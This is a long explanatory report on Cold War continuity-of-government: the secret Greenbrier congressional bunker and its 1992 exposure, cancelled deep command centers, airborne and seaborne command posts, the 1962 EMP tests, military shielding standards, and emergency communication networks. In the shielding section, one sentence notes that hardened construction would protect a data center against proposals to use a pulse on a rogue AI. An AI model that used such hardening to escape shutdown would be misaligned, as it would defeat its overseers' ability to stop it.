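Between 12 and 15 government employees maintained the bunker under the name of Forsythe Associates, a company that Army intelligence invented. Bugas estimated that they spent 15 or 20 percent of their time repairing the hotel's televisions and the rest on the bunker. The company was listed in the Arlington, Virginia, telephone book for as long as the bunker was in use, and it paid its staff from an account that the Army funded. Londis told CONELRAD that if a real customer called, the staff would say they were too busy for small jobs. His children did not know what he had done for a living until they read about it in 1992.

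Staff also had to hide the bunker's daily operations. Supplies arrived in the middle of the night, and the diesel generators ran at night, when people were less likely to notice the smoke. In winter, when the hotel was nearly empty, Bugas sometimes shut as many as 50 hotel employees and about 100 specialists in the bunker for 12 to 16 hours to test the equipment. Longer tests would have disrupted the hotel and made people suspicious. As a result, a bunker meant to support 1,100 people for weeks had full-scale rehearsals with only about 150 people for less than a day.

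### Sixty days or six months

Published figures for the bunker's supplies range from 40 days to six months. NPR's *The Secret Bunker Congress Never Used* (2011) gives six months for food, in the reporter's narration rather than in a quote from his interviewee, Conte. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) gives the same figure. HistoryNet, American Heritage and the nuclear science museum give 60 days, which the museum says was for 1,000 people. American Ancestors gives 40 days for supplies in general.

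Sixty days is the best-supported figure for food, although it seems to come mostly from tour guides and not from an inventory. The 40 days probably refers to fuel. Bugas, who had been responsible for the tanks, said their 42,000 gallons of diesel would last 40 to 45 days, which is about right for one of the three generators running near full power. He said one generator was enough for the whole site. If the public electricity supply failed, fuel would therefore have run out before food, whether the bunker held enough food for 60 days or six months. The fans that drew in filtered air would then have stopped, and without them the sealed bunker had about 72 hours of air.

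The site depended on a well three-quarters of a mile away for its water. The tanks inside held 75,000 gallons, or 68 gallons for each of 1,100 people. Spread across 60 days, that is just over a gallon per person per day, enough to drink but not to wash, cook and run a hospital.

Six weeks was a reasonable shelter stay for the danger the planners had in mind. It was three times the two-week stay planned for public shelters, and by then even heavy fallout would have faded enough for members of Congress to travel to less contaminated areas.

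### Getting Congress there

Secrecy made the Greenbrier bunker harder to use. Only congressional leaders knew about it, so someone would have had to tell the other 500 or so members where to go in a crisis. CONELRAD's *Greenbrier Bunker Notification* (2013) describes a November 1957 memo about this problem from H. Roemer McPhee, a White House lawyer, to the head of the Office of Defense Mobilization. McPhee opposed briefing all new members because the number of former members who knew the location would keep growing, and some current members would probably have forgotten it by the time of an emergency. He suggested that the president could announce the address in his emergency proclamation. Otherwise, each member could go to the nearest FBI office, prove his identity and have an agent open a sealed envelope.

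Broadcasting the address would have revealed the target to the Soviet Union just as Congress was setting off. The envelopes would have avoided that but taken up time, which was already the main problem. The Greenbrier was four or five hours from Washington by road, or an hour by air once everyone had reached a plane. Bugas said the bunker itself needed four to eight hours' notice to receive its occupants. The plan might have worked against bombers, which took hours to arrive, but by 1962, when the bunker opened, a Soviet missile could arrive in half an hour.

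Bugas answered that tension would build over days or weeks before a war, and Congress would leave while diplomats were still talking. The Cuban missile crisis, in the year the bunker opened, was that kind of emergency. Londis recalled that the staff had orders to stay at home or say where they were going, but nobody called them in, and Congress stayed in Washington. Gup's explanation is that the Soviet government would have noticed Congress leaving and might have taken it as a sign that the United States was about to strike first. Conte argued that the plan worked only if the United States was about to start the war itself, because otherwise it would not know when the war would begin.

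We can't be certain that this is why the leaders stayed, since neither Gup nor Conte cites a record of the decision, but the argument is strong. Evacuating early would have made war more likely and evacuating late would have been useless, which left only a short period when war was almost certain but the missiles had not yet been launched.

Many members might have refused to go anyway. Tip O'Neill, Speaker of the House from 1977 to 1987, told Gup that he lost interest when he heard his wife would not be coming. Bugas said that later plans did include families, with room for 1,400 dependents in a pressurized area next to the bunker. Londis also remembered arrangements for wives, at least those of the staff. Both accounts may be true if nobody told O'Neill about the change, which would be another drawback of secrecy. The larger number of people would also have strained the supplies, since food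 for 1,000 people for 60 days would feed 2,500 for only 24.

### How Gup found it

By early 1992 Gup had been writing about the government's doomsday plans for years. Smithsonian magazine traces the Greenbrier story to an anonymous tip, which Conte understands came from a federal employee who objected to spending money on the bunker after the Cold War. Gup, however, describes several sources, all from inside the national security community and none of them rebels. He told American Heritage that they described the bunker as an anachronism that had become self-perpetuating, and said the people who ran it feared reporters more than Soviet detection.

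Gup checked into the hotel in February. He says he went to the office of Ted Kleisner, the hotel's president, and told him he was writing for The Washington Post about a secret government installation under the building. But Kleisner told the Deseret News that Gup had booked to write a travel story, and that the hotel looked into his background because he asked for a room in the West Virginia wing, which nobody ever did. Both men agree that Kleisner flatly denied there was a bunker. The hotel tracked Gup's outgoing calls during his stay.

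The cover held up badly against someone who knew what to look for. Gup saw a high-speed shredder in the television repair shop and a row of books about nuclear war on Bugas's office shelves. When he telephoned Londis, by then 76 and retired in Florida, Londis repeated that he had only serviced televisions. Conte, who had suspicions but still did not know the truth, gave Gup the official line that the long-standing rumors were only rumors.

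Bugas and Kleisner wanted to tell Gup the secret and appeal to his patriotism, since he had told them he had killed stories before to protect national security. A Defense Department investigator vetoed the idea. It would probably have failed, because Gup says that nothing they could have shown him would have made him drop this story.

### The Post's decision

Congressional leaders met several times with the Post's editors to ask them not to reveal the location. Thomas Foley, the Speaker of the House, told the executive editor, Leonard Downie, that he would have to shut the bunker down if the newspaper published. Brent Scowcroft, the president's national security adviser, appealed to Katharine Graham of the Post, who told him the newspaper would do what it believed was right. Editors who heard Foley's appeal said he also worried about how an expensive secret bunker would make the House look.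 The House was already in trouble that spring over scandals at its bank and post office.

Downie decided that the story was historically significant and would not seriously endanger national security or anyone's life. He said the world had changed and the plan assumed a long warning that nobody could expect any more. He also recalled that members of Congress had told Gup they would not go without their families.

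The Washington Times learned of the story and published a shorter version first, on Friday, May 29, two days before Gup's article appeared in the Post's Sunday magazine. The Times's managing editor, Wesley Pruden, said it had never occurred to him that Foley could consider the bunker a security matter when the Cold War was over.

The five senior leaders of both parties confirmed the bunker's existence the same Friday. In a joint statement, they said they regretted the Post's decision and conceded that the bunker had always depended on secrecy because it was in a fixed place and could not withstand a direct nuclear blast. Richard Gephardt, the House majority leader, signed that statement and then issued his own, calling the bunker "a relic of the Cold War which probably ought to be mothballed", Deseret News reported.

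Some sources date the bunker's closure to 1992, when it stopped serving as a refuge for Congress, and others to 1995, when the government gave up the lease. Within a day of the Post's 1992 article, Foley wrote to the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, recommending that the government end its support for the bunker. The lease ended on July 31, 1995, according to a Defense Department letter reported in the Roanoke Times' *Pentagon Gives Back Posh Digs* (1995). Tours began that year, first for hotel employees. Most of the space later became a data storage facility for companies.

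### Did publication do harm?

Bugas never changed his mind about the article. He told PBS that it had done a disservice to the country's security, and he was proud of having kept the bunker ready for use at any time. Many people in White Sulphur Springs felt betrayed by an outsider. Gup argues that the exposure forced Congress to replace an archaic plan with a more realistic one, but outsiders can't check that. William Arkin, a journalist who has studied such sites, told NPR in 2011 that ordinary members of Congress probably know nothing about their new refuge, so the new plan seems to share at least one weakness of the old one.

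Both sides agree that publication ended the Greenbrier's usefulness as a secret shelter. This was a serious loss only if Congress would have left Washington in time, most members would have gone, and no enemy already knew the location. Missiles had made a timely evacuation doubtful from the day the bunker opened, and O'Neill's attitude counts against the assumption that most members would have gone. The end of the Cold War is a weaker argument for publishing than Pruden suggested, since the Soviet Union's missiles still existed in May 1992, most of them in Russia. But Downie did not need that argument, because the case that the bunker was unworkable would have been nearly as strong in 1970.

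What the Soviet Union knew about the bunker remains an open question, because neither Gup nor the men who ran it have pointed to any Soviet evidence. The government was concerned enough to consider whether satellites could detect heat from the generators. A spy could more easily have learned about the bunker by talking to residents of White Sulphur Springs, though he would probably have heard that it was for the president. This false rumor saved the hotel's managers from having to lie, but a Soviet planner who believed it would have had even more reason to assign the building a warhead.

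If Soviet intelligence had discovered the bunker, it would have had good reason to keep quiet. Congress could have gone on paying for the bunker, updating the bed assignments after each election and planning to gather in a place that was already on a target list. The owners at least learned from Gup's article that the secret was out.

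## Airborne, seaborne and road-mobile command posts

By the early 1960s, American planners expected Soviet missiles to become powerful and accurate enough to destroy any existing US bunker. They could either dig much deeper or put command posts in aircraft and ships, which gave missiles no fixed target. They designed two very deep bunkers but built neither, and relied on mobile posts instead. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a declassified history commissioned by the Pentagon, describes how that choice came about and the many doubts that remained afterwards.

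### The deep bunkers

In January 1962 Charles Hitch, the Pentagon's comptroller, proposed a Deep Underground Command Center to Robert McNamara, the defense secretary. It would lie 3,000 to 4,000 feet below ground near the Pentagon, survive direct hits by the largest Soviet weapons and support its occupants for about 30 days. Planners considered versions for 50 and 300 people. They estimated that it could withstand pressures of 5,000 to 10,000 psi, but some officials regarded the theoretical calculations behind that estimate as speculation.

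The best argument for the center was that the president could reach it. In a memo drafted for President Kennedy in November 1963 and quoted in The War Zone's *The Pentagon's Plan To Build A Secret Super Command Bunker*, McNamara's office described elevators and an underground transit line that would bring officials from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon to the center within 15 minutes. Hitch suggested that McNamara could work there one day every week or two, so he might already be inside if an attack came without warning.

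McNamara approved planning for the 50-person version in December 1963. The next month, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1964), the heads of the armed services, told him that even the 300-person version would be too small to run a war from. They called antennas the weakest link in a hardened communications system and warned that after a direct attack on Washington, the people below might be unable to send orders or get out. They accepted only that the center could be useful as an emergency shelter for the president. Later that year, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1964) estimated that they would need about 50 military staff for their own part of the work and about 175 more people for maintenance, communications, security and housekeeping. The military staff alone would have filled the 50-person version, leaving no room for the president.

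The Chiefs also had their own programs to protect. They put the cost of the 300-person version at $310 million, more than 36 percent of the five-year budget for the national command centers, and McNamara wanted to phase out the command post at Raven Rock if either version went ahead. Wainstein and colleagues assign the $310 million to the small version, probably by mistake, since the November 1963 memo matches the Chiefs' figure and gives $110 million for the small one. By February 1965 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1965) had softened their position and wrote that the center might protect the presidency better than anything they had.

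The House Armed Services Committee refused to fund the center, and President Johnson rejected it in 1965. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House adviser, recalled four decades later that Johnson swore at length and made clear he thought it "the stupidest idea he had ever heard". Keeny also recalled that the center was meant to survive a 20-megaton bomb and support people for several months, which doesn't match the plans, so his story is weak evidence for the details of the decision. Wainstein and colleagues found no recorded reason for the decision, but thought the Chiefs' doubts about communications may have been persuasive.

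Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, had a similar plan. Its Deep Underground Support Center, 3,500 feet down, was to house about 200 people for 30 days and survive a 100-megaton explosion. Its staff would have worked out which targets the first strikes had destroyed and planned further strikes, using computers too large to put in an aircraft. But the estimated cost rose from under $100 million to over $200 million, and the opening date slipped from 1965 to 1969. The cheapest site was a deep mine near Cripple Creek, Colorado, which was too far from SAC's headquarters in Nebraska. Senior Air Force officers also doubted that the center would survive future weapons that burrowed before exploding, and did not want SAC's work after an attack to depend on one place. SAC gave up the plan in 1963.

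Engineers began work in 1977 on another deep command center, with more than three miles of air tunnels, but the Pentagon canceled it in 1979, according to an Army history quoted in *Documents from The LBJ Library and Museum, Austin, TX*.

### Looking Glass and the president's aircraft

SAC began using an airborne command post before it gave up on the deep underground one. In July 1960 it put an aircraft, code-named Looking Glass, on alert at its headquarters base, ready to take off within 15 minutes. From February 1961 it kept one in the air at all times. The aircraft was an EC-135, a converted refueling tanker, and it carried a SAC general with a battle staff of nine. By June 1963 SAC had 17 of these command aircraft, including those at its subordinate headquarters, and 36 converted bombers to relay messages among the command aircraft, the government and the nuclear forces.

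In December 1964 SAC arranged for the general on board to become its acting commander automatically if he lost contact with the command system on the ground and saw a nuclear explosion over SAC's headquarters. He could then put the forces on their highest alert, and launch them if he received a valid order from the Joint Chiefs. Wainstein and colleagues note that in some circumstances a one-star general in an aircraft would have been the part of the chain of command most likely to survive.

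The president had a similar aircraft, the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, but it waited on the ground at Andrews Air Force Base, just outside Washington. According to the November 1963 memo, the crew would need 10 to 15 minutes to take off and another 10 to get clear of a 50-megaton explosion over the base. In April 1972 the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a Pentagon research body, reported that missiles from Soviet submarines could reach every base for command aircraft on 15-minute alert within 13.8 minutes. A surprise attack could therefore have destroyed the president's aircraft before it took off, even if he was already aboard.

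### Ships, trains and trucks

The Navy proposed a command ship near Washington. It converted the cruiser *Northampton*, which entered service in this role in 1962, and a second ship, the *Wright*, which followed in 1963. It kept one of them at sea at all times. The ships had more room than an aircraft and could at first operate for two weeks without much resupply, a period the Navy later extended to two months. But they had to cruise in or near the Chesapeake Bay to stay within reach of the president. They were slow, and even within the Navy most people thought a watchful enemy could track and sink them. The Navy had retired both by the end of 1970. Around then the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked it to study whether nuclear submarines could serve as command centers.

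The Army fitted out a train as a land-based alternative. In February 1961 a study group working for the Chiefs found the aircraft, the ship and the train all practicable enough to consider, but the next month the Chiefs approved trials of only the aircraft and the ship. The military later set up the Mobile Consolidated Command Center, a command post carried in a convoy of tractor-trailers. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a convoy can stay in one place for days without burning much fuel. However, it covers perhaps 50 miles in an hour and has to stay on roads, so it must leave early and stop somewhere the enemy has not noticed.

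### What moving gained and lost

Accuracy, which matters so much against a bunker, hardly helps against an aircraft in flight, because the attacker does not know where to aim and has to cover every place the aircraft might be. Suppose that it has flown at speed $v$ for a time $t$ since the attacker last knew its position, and that each warhead destroys any aircraft within a radius $r$. The number of warheads needed is then at least

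$$N = \left(\frac{vt}{r}\right)^2$$

and somewhat more in practice, since circles leave gaps unless they overlap.

The November 1963 memo allows a rough estimate of $r$. At 500 miles an hour, an aircraft covers about 80 miles in ten minutes, which would be the danger radius of a 50-megaton explosion. By the cube-root rule for blast, a one-megaton explosion would be dangerous out to about 22 miles. An hour after takeoff, the aircraft could be anywhere within 500 miles, and an attacker would need more than 500 one-megaton warheads to be sure of destroying it. The true danger radius is probably smaller, and the number of warheads higher, because a heavy aircraft climbs slowly at first and would not cover 80 miles in those ten minutes.

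This protection disappears if the aircraft stays in one area. If the attacker knew it was circling within 50 miles of a certain point, five or six warheads would be almost enough to destroy it. The 1972 review listed this weakness for Looking Glass, whose fairly small wartime orbit might tempt an enemy to fire a barrage into it. It also warned that enemy aircraft could home in on the command posts' distinctive radio signals, and that a gap in air defenses over the south-central United States might let them approach undetected.

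The main command posts of the 1960s compare as follows:

| Command post | Protection | Endurance | Time for the president to reach safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven Rock | 140 psi in 1963, later 400 psi | About 30 days sealed | About half an hour |
| Deep center near the Pentagon (never built) | 5,000 to 10,000 psi, estimated | About 30 days | 15 minutes |
| Command ship | Movement at sea | Two weeks, later two months | A flight of 30 to 60 minutes |
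| President's aircraft | Movement in the air | 15 hours without refueling, later 20; about 10 days with stops on the ground | The trip to Andrews, then 20 to 25 minutes |

An aircraft needs a runway, fuel and maintenance crews within a day or so, or a tanker that needs them too. The ten-day figure depended on the crew being able to keep landing at surviving airfields, which an attacker would also have reason to destroy. Underground posts had limited fuel and air, but they needed no outside supplies until those ran out.

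An EC-135 also had only about 900 square feet of floor, less than a tenth of what the planners wanted for even the 50-person deep center. Wainstein and colleagues describe it as little more than a platform for receiving and passing on orders. SAC told the Joint Chiefs that its staff aboard could not work out what remained of either side's forces or receive reports from SAC's own bombers and missiles. The government wanted presidents to be able to fight a nuclear war in stages, choosing targets as it went on, but canceling SAC's deep center had removed the place where staff would have done the work this required. Engineers hoped to make the computers small enough to fly, but a budget cut reduced the funding from $20 million to $1 million.

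Communications were difficult for both deep bunkers and airborne command posts. A very deep center, like Cheyenne Mountain, depended on cables and antennas near the surface, and Pentagon researchers eventually concluded that this limited its value. An aircraft carries its own antennas but still needs working links to other stations. During the Cuban missile crisis, SAC had serious delays in linking its dispersed bomber bases to Looking Glass. The 1972 review found that radio links between command aircraft in the United States and those overseas were unreliable under nuclear conditions.

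The military used both fixed and mobile command posts. In 1960 the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group proposed linking the two, with detectors that would show when a bomb had destroyed a fixed center so that a mobile one could take over. The system McNamara approved in 1962 was close to this. Its fixed centers were in the Pentagon and at Raven Rock, and its mobile posts were the ships and the president's aircraft. The mobile posts used the larger staffs and records of the fixed centers for as long as those centers survived. McNamara's office estimated in 1963 that six to ten 10-megaton weapons could destroy the fixed centers and their communications, leaving only the aircraft and ships.

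But a president might have preferred a comfortable bunker to an aircraft. One Pentagon official warned against making Raven Rock more attractive than the aircraft, since the bunker could not survive an attack by the Soviet R-36 missile. "This choice would guarantee suicide" for whoever made it, he wrote. Many officials doubted that a president would go anywhere at all. A White House aide said that the closer an emergency came, the more the president needed to be in Washington, and national leaders had not moved to any of the alternate command posts during the Cuban crisis. In 1968 the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group judged that Soviet missiles could very probably kill the president, the vice president and the 14 remaining successors within five or six minutes of the first launch. Better command posts could not solve this, because none was close enough to reach in that time. George W. Bush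 spent much of September 11, 2001 in the air, but he was already away from Washington when the attacks began.

### Britain scatters its ministers

Britain first planned to put its whole central government in one place. *Planning For the End* (2021), from the British defense blog Thin Pinstriped Line, says that from the mid-1950s until 1968 the plan was to move the government to an underground site at Corsham, in the west of England. The site was large and fixed, and planners assumed that the Soviet Union had found it and aimed warheads at it.

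A secret plan called Python replaced it. According to Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Art of Officialdom After the Apocalypse (Part 1)* (2021), chosen ministers would have dispersed around the country with small teams that included military planners. At least one group might have gone to sea. Military Wiki, citing a Scottish newspaper, says that the royal yacht *Britannia* or the naval support ship *Engadine* would have sailed with other ships from Oban or Mallaig, on Scotland's west coast. Corsham remained only as a place where the groups might gather some time after an attack.

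Scattering works even if each group is likely to die. If six groups each had a one in three chance of surviving, and their fates were independent, the chance that at least one survived would be $1-(2/3)^6$, or 91 percent. Independence is the weak assumption, because a spy who obtained the list of hiding places would have endangered every group, as would a prime minister who waited too long to send the ministers out of London.

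A surviving Python group would also have had to find out whether any of the others were alive and which minister was now in charge. American planners similarly worried that the president's most senior surviving successor might be hard to identify, locate and connect to the forces. Python's small teams might have preserved a lawful government, but they could not have run the country. Subterranea Britannica's *Struggle for Survival* describes how Britain would have left domestic affairs to regional commissioners once central government stopped working.

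### The aircraft today

The United States settled on aircraft larger than the EC-135, which was too cramped. In December 1971, a Pentagon council chose a plan to have seven Boeing 747 command posts in the air in 1975, but the Air Force ended up with four, which it now flies as the E-4B. Strategic Air Command had declared the EC-135 completely inadequate in the 1960s, but it kept flying as Looking Glass, the command's airborne command post, until the Navy's E-6B replaced it in the 1990s.

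The E-4B's successor is the E-4C, based on the newer 747-8. In April 2024 the Air Force awarded the contract, worth about $13 billion, to Sierra Nevada Corporation, now called SNC. SNC (2025) announced that it had made the first test flight on August 7, 2025, and that tests to settle the design would continue into 2026. Mesch (2025), in *SAOC begins flight testing*, reported that four 747-8s were at the company's plant in Dayton, Ohio, awaiting conversion. The jets came from Korean Air, and SNC will convert two first under a contract that allows for up to eight, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Sierra Nevada Corporation (SNC) begins flight trials of first E-4C SAOC for U.S. Air Force*.

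Mobility is expensive. The War Zone converts the $310 million for the 300-person deep center to about $2.6 billion in 2020 dollars, a fifth of the E-4C contract. This comparison understates the bunker's relative cost, because the Chiefs said the $310 million covered little more than construction, while the E-4C contract also pays for ground systems and training equipment. But an airborne command post has to be replaced when its airframe wears out, and work on the E-4C is not due to finish until July 2036, about 60 years after the first E-4s entered service.

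## Electromagnetic pulse protection and emergency communications

Command posts in mountains and aircraft needed working electronics and links to their forces. The high-altitude nuclear tests of 1962 cast doubt on whether either would survive a nuclear attack. American engineers later learned to shield the most important sites. The government also paid for several emergency networks, most of which carried far less traffic than the ordinary telephone system but could keep working after it failed.

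### What the 1962 tests damaged

Starfish Prime, a 1.4-megaton American nuclear test, knocked out streetlights 900 miles away in Hawaii at about 11 p.m. Hawaiian time on July 8. The most careful study of its effects there is *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?* (Vittitoe, 1989), which draws on repair records, old notes and the memories of the foreman whose crews fixed the lights. Vittitoe worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers American nuclear weapons.

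About 30 strings of streetlights went out, roughly 1 percent of the lights in the system. A severe storm typically knocked out about four strings. The surviving notes list only 23 repairs, but each took about five minutes, and the foreman said his crews had skipped some of the paperwork. The number of lamps is less certain, because newspapers reported about 300, but 30 strings with the usual 20 lamps each would make 600.

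The damage was slight. Each string of lamps had a fuse made of two small lead disks with a thin gap between them. If a wire broke, the voltage would jump the gap and melt a path through the lead, so current could bypass the string. The pulse triggered some of these fuses when nothing was broken. No lamps burned out, and workers could often repair a fuse by filing the disks and putting them back.

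Vittitoe estimated the peak field at Honolulu at 5,600 volts per meter, which he judged accurate to within a factor of two. Some wires happened to run in a direction that let voltage build up as the pulse swept along them. He calculated that the voltage on one such string of lights was just enough to fire its fuse, which fits with most strings surviving. He also ruled out the theory that the flash had tripped the lights' photocells, because they had built-in delays.

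Futurescience's *EMP History* adds that the explosion set off burglar alarms and damaged a telephone company's microwave link. According to the American Physical Society, it also damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit. The main cause of the satellite damage was radiation trapped in the Earth's magnetic field, so shielding against a pulse would not have saved the satellites.

The Soviet Union tested over land crossed by long communication lines. The fullest account in English is Seguine (1995), *US-Russian meeting*, a memo on a talk that two Russian military scientists gave at an American weapons laboratory. They described an explosion about 185 miles above Kazakhstan in October 1962. The memo gives its yield only as several hundred kilotons. The explosion disabled an overhead telephone line about 340 miles long, burning its fuses and triggering or destroying the gas-filled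 tubes meant to protect it from lightning. The scientists reported currents of 1,500 to 3,400 amperes.

A telecommunications cable more than 600 miles long also switched itself off, although it lay three feet underground in a sheath of lead and steel tape, and someone had to reset it by hand. The scientists blamed the slow, late part of the pulse for this shutdown and the fast, early part for the damage to the overhead line. The early part also damaged military diesel generators, the kind a bunker relies on when the public power supply fails.

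This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Hawaii. The scientists spoke through interpreters more than 30 years later, and their hosts could not inspect the lines. In *Response of long lines to nuclear high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP)*, Greetsai, Kozlovsky and colleagues (1998) also traced the overhead line's failure to damaged protective devices, but one of the two scientists in Seguine's memo was a coauthor. The memo mentions only the "destruction of power supply" at Karaganda and fuses that burned, while popular accounts describe a burning power station there.

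Still, it is plausible that the smaller Soviet bomb did more harm. The Soviet lines were much closer to the explosion and hundreds of miles long, whereas the Honolulu circuit that Vittitoe studied was about 3,000 feet long. The Russians reported early fields of 10,000 to 50,000 volts per meter, two to nine times his estimate for Honolulu. Vittitoe warned that Starfish was not a worst case and that a similar explosion over the central United States would produce a stronger pulse.

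### How to shield a site

MIL-STD-188-125-1 is the American military standard for protecting fixed sites. Its 1998 edition, *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities* (US Department of Defense, 1998), describes the method in detail. The Pentagon revised the standard in 2021, according to *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based Facilities Performing Critical, Time-Urgent Missions* (GlobalSpec, 2021). *Nuclear Environments and Effects Standards* (Scott and Rooney, 2018) dates the first work on such standards to the early 1980s, about 20 years after the tests.

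Builders start by enclosing the equipment in a metal box, usually steel or copper, with every seam welded or otherwise sealed. An incoming pulse drives currents through the metal that largely cancel the field inside, so ordinary computers and radios can work there without special hardening. The same construction would protect a data center, which is a problem for proposals to use a pulse against a rogue AI.

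People need air, water and doors, so the box must have openings. A metal duct carries radio waves only above a cutoff frequency, which for a square duct of width $a$ is

$$f_c = \frac{c}{2a}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. The standard requires a cutoff of at least 1.5 gigahertz, which means a duct no more than 10 centimeters wide. Waves below the cutoff still enter the duct but die away along it. Over a length $L$, a wave of frequency $f$ weakens by

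$$A = \frac{54.6\,L}{c}\sqrt{f_c^2-f^2}$$

decibels. The standard asks for at least 80 decibels at 1 gigahertz, which reduces the field to a ten-thousandth, so a duct 10 centimeters wide has to be about 40 centimeters long. Most of a pulse's energy is at lower frequencies, which the duct blocks even better. For a large air intake, builders pack many narrow metal tubes side by side. They must not run a wire through any of them, because the wire would carry the pulse inside.

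A doorway eight feet across lets in waves above about 60 megahertz, so the standard calls for two metal doors, one behind the other, with interlocks that keep at least one closed except in an emergency evacuation.

Power cables need different treatment because they have to carry current into the box. A surge arrester diverts current to the shield when the voltage jumps, and a filter lets through the slowly alternating mains current but blocks the fast pulse. To test both together, engineers inject a current into each wire that rises to 2,500 amperes within 20 billionths of a second, and no more than 10 amperes may reach the inside. The devices also have to survive a much slower surge lasting many seconds, like the one that shut down the Soviet cable.

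Under the standard, optical fiber is preferred for telephone and data lines because glass does not conduct the pulse. Equipment outside the metal box converts the electrical signal to light, and a glass fiber with no metal in it carries the light inside through a narrow tube. The site must also have its own protected generators and be able to operate without public electricity. Antennas can't work inside a metal box, so engineers have to protect them separately.

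A site can lose this protection without anyone noticing, because a corroded door seal or a new cable through the wall does not affect daily work. Engineers therefore test the shield when builders finish it and again once the equipment is running, and they must repeat the tests at least every seven years. Outsiders can't check whether the test currents match the worst pulse an enemy could produce, because the document that defines the threat is secret.

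The military also moved equipment back into Cheyenne Mountain in 2015 to protect it from a pulse. News reports linked the move to a $700 million contract with the defense company Raytheon, but that figure probably overstates the move's cost, since the contract also covered work at two other bases. Admiral William Gortney, then the commander of NORAD, announced the move that April and said the military wanted "to be able to communicate in there". Such communication depends on links that run far beyond the mountain.

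### Links for use after an attack

In the 1960s the telephone company AT&T laid cross-country cables designed to survive a nuclear war. The cables bypassed big cities, lay about four feet underground, and connected buried stations that had their own generators. Amplifiers boosted the signal every few miles. The military's telephone network, AUTOVON, used AT&T's lines, and its switches could reroute calls if part of the network was lost. Burial protected the cables from blast but, as the Soviet cable had shown, not from the slow part of a pulse. They also needed metal sheaths and surge protection.

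AT&T also built a group of hardened sites called Project Offices, mostly in Virginia, Maryland and North Carolina. The company has never explained what they were for and called them only "central facilities". People who helped build the one in Chatham County, North Carolina, known locally as Big Hole, described a structure 30 feet underground, as big as a department store, with copper-covered walls and large springs beneath it. The copper may have been meant to shield against an electromagnetic pulse. A North Carolina newspaper reported that the sites were bunkers for government and military officials, but their equipment suggests that they were at least partly relay stations. The one near Hagerstown, Maryland, reportedly linked Raven Rock with Fort Bragg, a large Army base in North Carolina.

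These sites had antennas for tropospheric scatter, in which one station aims a powerful beam just above the horizon and a distant station picks up the small part that the lower atmosphere scatters down to it. Such a link could replace a chain of exposed relay towers over a few hundred miles. Some sites outlasted the Cold War. County permits show $61.1 million of work at Peters Mountain, Virginia, between 2007 and 2014, and Big Hole seems to have closed in 2008.

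Very low frequency radio uses waves miles long, which follow the curve of the Earth for thousands of miles and penetrate some way into seawater. Explosions in the upper atmosphere disturb it less than they disturb shortwave radio. But the transmitters on land are enormous, and one warhead could destroy the Navy's station at Cutler, Maine, where the tallest towers are almost 1,000 feet. Aircraft trailing a wire several miles long could take over, although a long wire also picks up energy from a pulse. Vittitoe cites a report that three of the 1962 tests triggered the surge arresters on an aircraft with such an antenna.

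In the 1980s the Air Force began building the Ground Wave Emergency Network, a set of unstaffed radio relay stations with towers about 300 feet tall. Their low-frequency signals traveled along the ground, so they did not depend on the upper atmosphere. Engineers protected the stations against an electromagnetic pulse but not against a nearby explosion. Instead, the network relied on having many stations, each able to pass a message to several neighbors and so bypass any that an attack had destroyed. The Air Force built fewer than 60 before Congress stopped paying for more in the 1990s.

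From 1967 to 1991, the Air Force kept a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads, for use if all other communications failed. The crew would record an order and launch the missile, which would broadcast the order to bombers and missile crews below. Height increased the transmitter's range for the same reason that it widens the area a pulse reaches, and a Minuteman climbs higher than the 250 miles at which Starfish Prime exploded. The Soviet Perimeter system also used rockets to broadcast orders.

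| Link | What it could carry | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T cable of the late 1960s | Up to about 32,000 telephone calls, both ways | An unbroken cable and power for every amplifier |
| Tropospheric scatter | Dozens of calls, both ways | Two large stations within a few hundred miles of each other |
| Very low frequency radio | Tens to hundreds of bits a second, usually one way | A huge transmitter on land or an aircraft in flight |
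| Ground Wave Emergency Network | Short text messages | Enough surviving relay stations |
| Minuteman with a transmitter | One recorded message of up to 90 seconds, one way | A surviving crew and silo, and forces with working receivers |

The communication links that needed the least surviving equipment also had the lowest data rates. At 50 bits a second and five bits per character, a coded order of 30 characters takes three seconds to send, but a page of 2,000 characters takes more than three minutes. Such links could carry an order to launch nuclear forces, but they were too slow for finding out what had survived across a country or for governing it.

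### Protected but still connected

Shielding and alternative routes were meant to keep command posts in contact. The Department of Defense's standard describes the sites it covers as "nodes" in a network and warns that the loss of one could cause the rest to fail. Every protective device therefore has to let the site's own signals through. A filter removes energy at the wrong frequencies and a fiber link keeps out electric current, but neither blocks false orders, so a harmful message in the right format would enter even a perfectly shielded bunker as easily as any other.

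The false alarm of November 1979 spread from Cheyenne Mountain in much this way, over links that worked as designed. Extra routes would not have helped either, because they protect against broken links. They can also give an intruder more ways in.

The nuclear forces had safeguards against false orders and warnings. Crews checked codes before they acted, and NORAD staff compared warnings with data from individual radars and satellites. These safeguards were separate from the shielding and depended on the secrecy of the codes and the judgment of the people who used them. One-way radio links also limited what an intruder could do, because a crew that was deceived by a false order still could not leak information back over the same link.

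Disconnecting a site's outside lines is the surest protection against intrusion. The standard recommends this for public power lines, using a switch that cuts them off when a pulse arrives or that staff can open during an alert. A site with its own generators loses little by disconnecting from public power, but a command post without data lines can't receive warnings or send orders.

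## What the United States programs cost and how the money was hidden

The United States paid for bunkers, command aircraft and emergency networks for more than forty years, but no complete public account of the cost exists. The closest is a study of all US spending on nuclear weapons, and shelters are a small part of it. Most of the evidence about the secret continuity program of the 1980s comes from reporters and their unnamed sources.

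### What *Atomic Audit* counts

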